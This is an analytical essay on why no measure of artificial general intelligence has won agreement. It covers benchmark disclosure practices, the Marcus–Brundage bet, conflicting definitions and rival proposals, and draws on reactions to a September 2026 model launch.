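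Using several agents makes it even harder to tell which part of a system is responsible for its score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry in which several agents write and test programs for the same puzzle in separate workspaces, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. The entry scored 87% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Frieder credits the combination of many design and training choices rather than any single component, so attributing the score to the underlying Qwen model would be misleading.

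A team of models could still be an AGI if it works without human help, because most definitions concern what a system can do, not how many parts it has. But comparing the team with people requires more care. Copies of one model have the same knowledge, so a team of them mainly gains extra attempts and a chance to catch mistakes. Different models can also cover one another's gaps, as a hospital's staff do. If the question is whether AI can replace an organisation, it makes sense to compare the team with a team of people. If the claim is that the team matches one person, its cost and number of attempts should appear next to the score.

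### What a score report should disclose

ARC Prize already publishes its testing software, its settings for each model and replays of the games. A report of any score that someone might use as evidence of AGI should include:

- **Every model that contributed**, and how many tasks each one handled.
- **The harness and its version**, including its instructions and what it keeps between steps. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a rewrite of the standard harness's instructions, which now explicitly invite models to carry information forward. Two "standard" scores may therefore come from different conditions.
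- **The tools** available to the system and to the people in the human baseline.
- **The reasoning effort**, and which other levels the testers tried. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the model's 30.2% came from high effort only, because there was little time for testing. It might have done better at maximum effort.
- **The set of tasks and the number of attempts**, with any rule for repeating a task or choosing the best result.
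- **The cost and any spending limit.** ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but all of Astra's runs in September cost more. A model that had to stop at the cap might have scored higher with Astra's budget.

Companies should also say when they change a published score. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI altered five figures in its launch post for Astra after publishing it. The model's reported rate of made-up answers on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model, harness and grading are still changing. He proposed that companies explain each revision, which would let readers tell a corrected mistake from a more favourable test.

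## Why no measure has won agreement

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within two weeks, people had compared it with many of the best-known definitions of AGI and reached opposite conclusions.

Greg Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he was less definite when he spoke at length. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the launch, he called AGI "blurry". He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but it had not happened that way. He thought some model would soon cross "most people's AGI threshold", and that it might be Astra, the model before it or the one after. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept",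 according to a news report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

A survey could find out where most people's threshold lies, but an opinion poll is what Turing had wanted to avoid.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived," without defining AGI. In March he had described it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). His September post didn't mention that test, and nobody had shown that Astra could pass it.

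ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, although one of the launch's most quoted scores came from its games. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, replied to Brockman on launch day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He asked whether it could do any of ten tasks from his December 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. As far as he knew, no AI had done any of them.

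Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list these tasks:

- follow a new film, explain its characters and plot twists, and know when to laugh
- understand a new novel equally well
- write engaging obituaries and short biographies without making things up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
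- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. Developers may tailor a system to a task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and will let a panel of judges decide.

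They agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Failure would be much weaker evidence against it, because by their own count four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert and four are at the limits of the most proficient people. A system that could do only what ordinary adults and experts can do would therefore complete six tasks, too few to win the bet. Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of the "well-educated adult" in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes a similar complaint and adds that Marcus also helped to develop the Hendrycks definition.

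Astra's results are relevant to two of the bet's tasks. It learned ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do, although these games are much simpler than most commercial ones. It also converted a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, into a form a computer could check. The bet requires a system to do this for 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without failing once.

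### Opposite verdicts from the same evidence

A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since 1950. It found no generally accepted test for AGI. It also pointed out that a different, more capable OpenAI model had produced the Navier–Stokes solution, which therefore could not count as Astra's achievement.

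Some tests give odd results when applied to current models. A machine passes the Lovelace Test, for example, if it creates something that its designers can't explain from its design. This was a demanding standard for programs that people wrote line by line. But nobody can fully trace how a large language model produces a poem, so on a loose reading of the test, the model passes with almost every poem it writes. The same model would start to fail if researchers learned to explain it completely.

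Other definitions give clearer answers, but the answers conflict. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas says that AGI arrived when machines "started to have language". Under OpenAI's charter, Astra would count as AGI only if it outperformed people at most economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of such work.

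| Definition or test | Evidence in September 2026 | Was Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended ability through language (Agüera y Arcas) | Models do many tasks that nobody trained them for | Yes, and so were earlier models |
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 had passed with a persona | Probably |
| Ten cognitive domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No published grades for Astra | Unknown |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | Human-level efficiency in one set of games | Not shown |
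| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | No GDPval score at launch | Not shown |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | None completed, as far as Marcus knew | Not shown |
| Creating a billion-dollar company (Huang in March) | No known example | Not shown |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* had reached a similar result with evidence from 2024 and 2025. In it, J. E. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on levels of ability, psychological profiles or efficient learning did not. The economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The claim was itself about task performance, which favored definitions of that kind. Still, a person could accept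 every score in the evidence and argue either that current systems are AGI or that they are not.

### Different purposes

People want a measure of AGI for different reasons. A scientist wants one that explains and predicts behaviour, while a forecaster needs a question with a clear answer on a known date. The parties to a contract need a condition that a court could verify, such as the profit threshold that OpenAI once agreed with Microsoft. A regulator needs a warning before any harm occurs.

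Economists may want a different measure. Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia told Roytburg that AGI would show up in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors believed the AI leaders who talk of 10% growth, real rates would be near 10%, but they are far lower. This is a sensible measure of what investors expect AI to do to the economy, but a weak measure of intelligence, because a brilliant system would hardly affect growth if laws or slow-moving companies kept people from using it.

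People can define a word differently for different purposes without a dispute. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables under tariff law, and botanists went on calling them fruit. AGI causes more trouble because people use evidence for one meaning of the term to support claims about another. An investor who hears that "AGI has arrived" may think of mass automation when the evidence is a score on a set of games.

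Differences in purpose also can't explain why people with the same purpose disagree. Chollet and Hendrycks both want a scientific measure, but Chollet scores learning and Hendrycks scores a list of abilities.

### An essentially contested concept

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people will never stop disagreeing about some concepts, such as art and democracy, even when they reason well. Two critics may know everything about the urinal that Marcel Duchamp submitted to an exhibition in 1917 and still disagree about whether it is art. Gallie called such concepts essentially contested. They express approval as well as describe, people can rank their parts differently, and new cases can change how people apply them. People who disagree about them also know that others dispute their use, and they appeal to a shared example.

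Aguilera Briones thinks that "intelligence" has several of these features, but leaves open whether the rival definitions share an example. The human mind is an obvious candidate, since most definitions of AGI are based on it. But they focus on different aspects of it, such as how fast a child learns or the range of jobs that adults do.

Gallie's account predicts that better test results alone won't end the argument, which fits what happened in September. But it may make the dispute look deeper than it is. If everyone specified "AGI by work" or "AGI by learning", many of the conflicting verdicts in the table would become compatible. Gallie's account explains only the dispute that would remain, about which kind of AGI deserves the most money, attention or alarm.

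Convention can also settle what a disputed word means. Astronomers argued about what counts as a planet until the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition in 2006. Some still object to the result, but textbooks now list eight planets. No organisation has comparable authority to define "AGI".

### Interests in the verdict

Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, and Huang plainly did. According to The Next Web, Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and held $99 billion in shares of its own customers. In his post, Huang also promised OpenAI 400,000 more Nvidia chips.

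Critics have stakes too, though usually smaller ones. Marcus has his reputation as a sceptic and a public bet at stake, and ARC Prize exists to find things that people still learn more easily than machines. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people and companies trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement.

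Financial interests help explain who makes the boldest announcements, but they predict less well what people say. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had as much reason as anyone to celebrate AGI, but he had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. A financial interest in a claim is a good reason to ask for the definition before the results come in, so that nobody can choose one to fit them, but it does not make the claim false.

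### Tests that lose their force

Once a score brings money or prestige, it becomes a poorer guide to the ability it is meant to measure, an effect economists call Goodhart's law. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, says that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

Researchers then design harder tests, and companies accuse them of moving the goalposts. Forrester considers this the biggest mistake independent critics make. The accusation is sometimes fair, but dropping chess as a test was a reasonable response to evidence. Many people thought championship chess required general intelligence until Deep Blue showed that it didn't.

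One way to tell the difference is to check whether the new demand follows from a definition its supporters had already published. ARC Prize's tests, for example, follow from the definition Chollet published in 2019.

Tests become less reliable over time, so no single benchmark lasts, but this does not explain why people disagree about definitions. Even a perfectly secure test of learning would not satisfy someone who thinks AGI means doing most paid work.

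### The thermometer problem

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that AGI has a "philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". Researchers need a theory of general intelligence to tell whether a test measures it, but they can't check that theory without a test.

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang described the same circle in the history of the thermometer. A mercury thermometer is accurate if mercury expands evenly as it gets warmer. To check that, one must compare the expansion with the true temperature, but measuring the true temperature requires an accurate thermometer.

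The choice of liquid affected the temperature reading. Suppose we fill three thermometers, one each with mercury, alcohol and water, mark 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and divide the space between into equal degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees Celsius, so one reading on the water thermometer can correspond to two temperatures.

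Scientists escaped the circle gradually. They started with the sense of touch and built instruments that mostly agreed with it. The instruments were more consistent, so people began to trust them over touch, for example when a cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without assuming a theory of heat. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities agreed well. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then developed a definition of temperature that didn't depend on any particular substance, and scientists used it to correct the instruments.

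Measures of intelligence have made some of the same progress. People agree on which is more intelligent in clear cases, such as an adult and a toddler or GPT-5 and GPT-4, and any measure that reversed these rankings would lose credibility. Human IQ tests do well on a check like Regnault's, since the common factors from independently built sets of tests correlate very highly. For AI, one could split a large and varied collection of tasks in half and check whether systems rank in the same order on both halves. The conflicting rankings of the best models in 2026 suggest that today's collections would fail this check for the systems people most want to compare.

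Agreeing on a measure is harder for intelligence than it was for temperature, for three reasons. First, companies train their models with the tests in mind, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring the temperature of water. Second, temperature has reliable fixed points, whereas "the human level" depends on which humans the tester picks. Third, nothing happens between two minds that is comparable to the way any two objects left in contact settle at the same temperature, whatever they are made of. That behavior was strong evidence that temperature was a single quantity.

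Intelligence may not be a single quantity. People used "heat" for both temperature and the amount of heat until Joseph Black distinguished them in the 1760s. Melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat while its temperature stays the same, so the two must differ. "Intelligence" may likewise cover separate quantities, perhaps existing skill and the ability to learn, and each could then have its own reliable scale.

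Even a perfect measure would not settle when a system becomes AGI. We can use a perfect thermometer to find the temperature at which water boils, because the water changes abruptly at that point, but not the temperature at which a day becomes hot, because "hot" depends on who is asking and why. If AI systems changed abruptly, for example by suddenly becoming able to learn any job, the threshold would be easy to find, but so far their abilities have improved at different times and speeds.

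### How much definitions explain about dates

Forecasts of AGI vary by decades, partly because people are forecasting different things. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast moved by 69 years when the question changed from every task to every occupation. Sarma and colleagues compare this with two smaller shifts. The forecast for every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which used the same definition, and asking about a single definition in different ways can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Changing the definition therefore had about five times the effect of either.

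Some of the 69 years probably reflects a reaction to the wording, so it doesn't follow that definitions cause five-sixths of the disagreement. The uncertainty is also large when the definition stays fixed. The combined forecast for every task gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often expect very different dates for AGI. They disagree about whether current methods will keep improving with more computing power, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how fast its abilities will grow. A shared definition would show which of these disagreements are real but would not resolve them.

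### Saying that AGI is already here

In *Nature* in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. They point out that we don't expect people to be perfect or to have expertise in every field. A historian who can't do physics and sometimes misremembers a date is still intelligent, so in their view it is unfair to demand more of a machine.

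Agüera y Arcas adds a reason to think that language models are general. Predicting the next word well requires knowledge of almost everything people write about. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some patients who lose it after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. He says that language models have no such clean separation, so people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

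The comparison with people is fair, but we forgive the historian for not knowing physics partly because we assume she can do a great deal else, such as remember yesterday and learn a new job in a few months. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less than they have. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Chen and colleagues are right that general intelligence can have gaps, but they still need to say which gaps would rule it out. Much of the disagreement among the other definitions is about which gaps those are.

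### Keeping the term and judging the definitions

Aguilera Briones would keep "AGI" and set up a public procedure for judging definitions of it. The best argument for this is that governments and companies already make decisions based on the term, so if nobody examines the definitions openly, whoever has the most influence will choose one. He proposes scoring each definition on five criteria, then asking who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify that result and who may change the definition later.

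These questions are useful even without the scores. Huang's announcement does badly on them, since he sells the chips, stated no definition and named nobody who could check the claim. The bet between Marcus and Brundage does much better. They expected different outcomes, will accept the same judges and can't profit, because the money goes to charity. They also published their change to the mathematics task while the bet was still open.

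People who can't agree on a definition may not agree on criteria for judging one either. Aguilera Briones accepts that his criteria contain value judgments and wants users to be able to challenge them. He also chose and scored the definitions himself, so nobody knows whether other assessors would reach the same results. Even a definition with independent authors and a fair procedure for changing it can measure the wrong thing.

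### Replacing AGI with adaptability

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think the word "general" is the problem. They argue that people are specialists whom evolution shaped for survival, and that we feel general only because we don't notice what we can't do. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess because other people are so bad at it, but ordinary computers play far better than he does.

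Goldfeder and colleagues propose a replacement, superhuman adaptable intelligence, which is the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and to do useful things that people can't. Its obvious measure is how quickly a system learns a new task. It would also let developers build specialised systems, which the researchers expect to outperform systems that spread their resources over everything.

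Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say that brains are general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of these, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but it matters less than they think, because intelligence can be general without handling every problem, just as a doctor can be a general practitioner without being able to treat every illness.

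The new term also has problems that earlier definitions had. Someone has to decide which tasks are important, just as OpenAI's definition requires someone to decide which work is economically valuable. Goldfeder and colleagues reject that definition because testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks, but so would testing whether a system can learn "anything important". It is also hard to compare how fast models learn when nobody knows what their training contained. The emphasis on learning is still an improvement for anyone who wants to know how a system will handle work that doesn't exist yet.

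### Dropping AGI as a goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the term creates an illusion of consensus and makes choices about values look purely technical. They want researchers to pursue more specific goals, and a wider range of people to help choose them. A team trying to build AGI has to pick a definition before it can say what success would look like and who would benefit, whereas a team trying to detect a certain cancer earlier can say both from the start.

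Hanna and Bender make a more political case, that promises of AGI help companies attract public and private money and avoid accountability. They point to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, and to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They suggest asking, when someone invokes AGI, which social or political problems that person wants to cover up.

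Part of their argument is now outdated. They describe a chatbot as a program that is proficient at one thing, predicting words, and doubt that such a program could do science autonomously. AI systems have since solved famous mathematical problems. But their point about vagueness doesn't depend on what the systems can do, and knowing what a company is promising matters more when its system is powerful.

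Developers can make serious decisions without the term "AGI". Fried reported that OpenAI delayed Astra to add safety testing after determining that the model might reach a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. That threshold concerns whether a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This ability is much easier to test for than AGI, and it matters whether or not the model can follow a film.

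Relying only on specific goals and thresholds is a problem because somebody has to think of them in advance. A system that is fairly good at everything may have effects that no single test would predict, such as replacing a whole department whose jobs nobody had tested separately. Researchers therefore have a reason to keep measuring breadth, though they could do so without declaring that any particular score counts as AGI.
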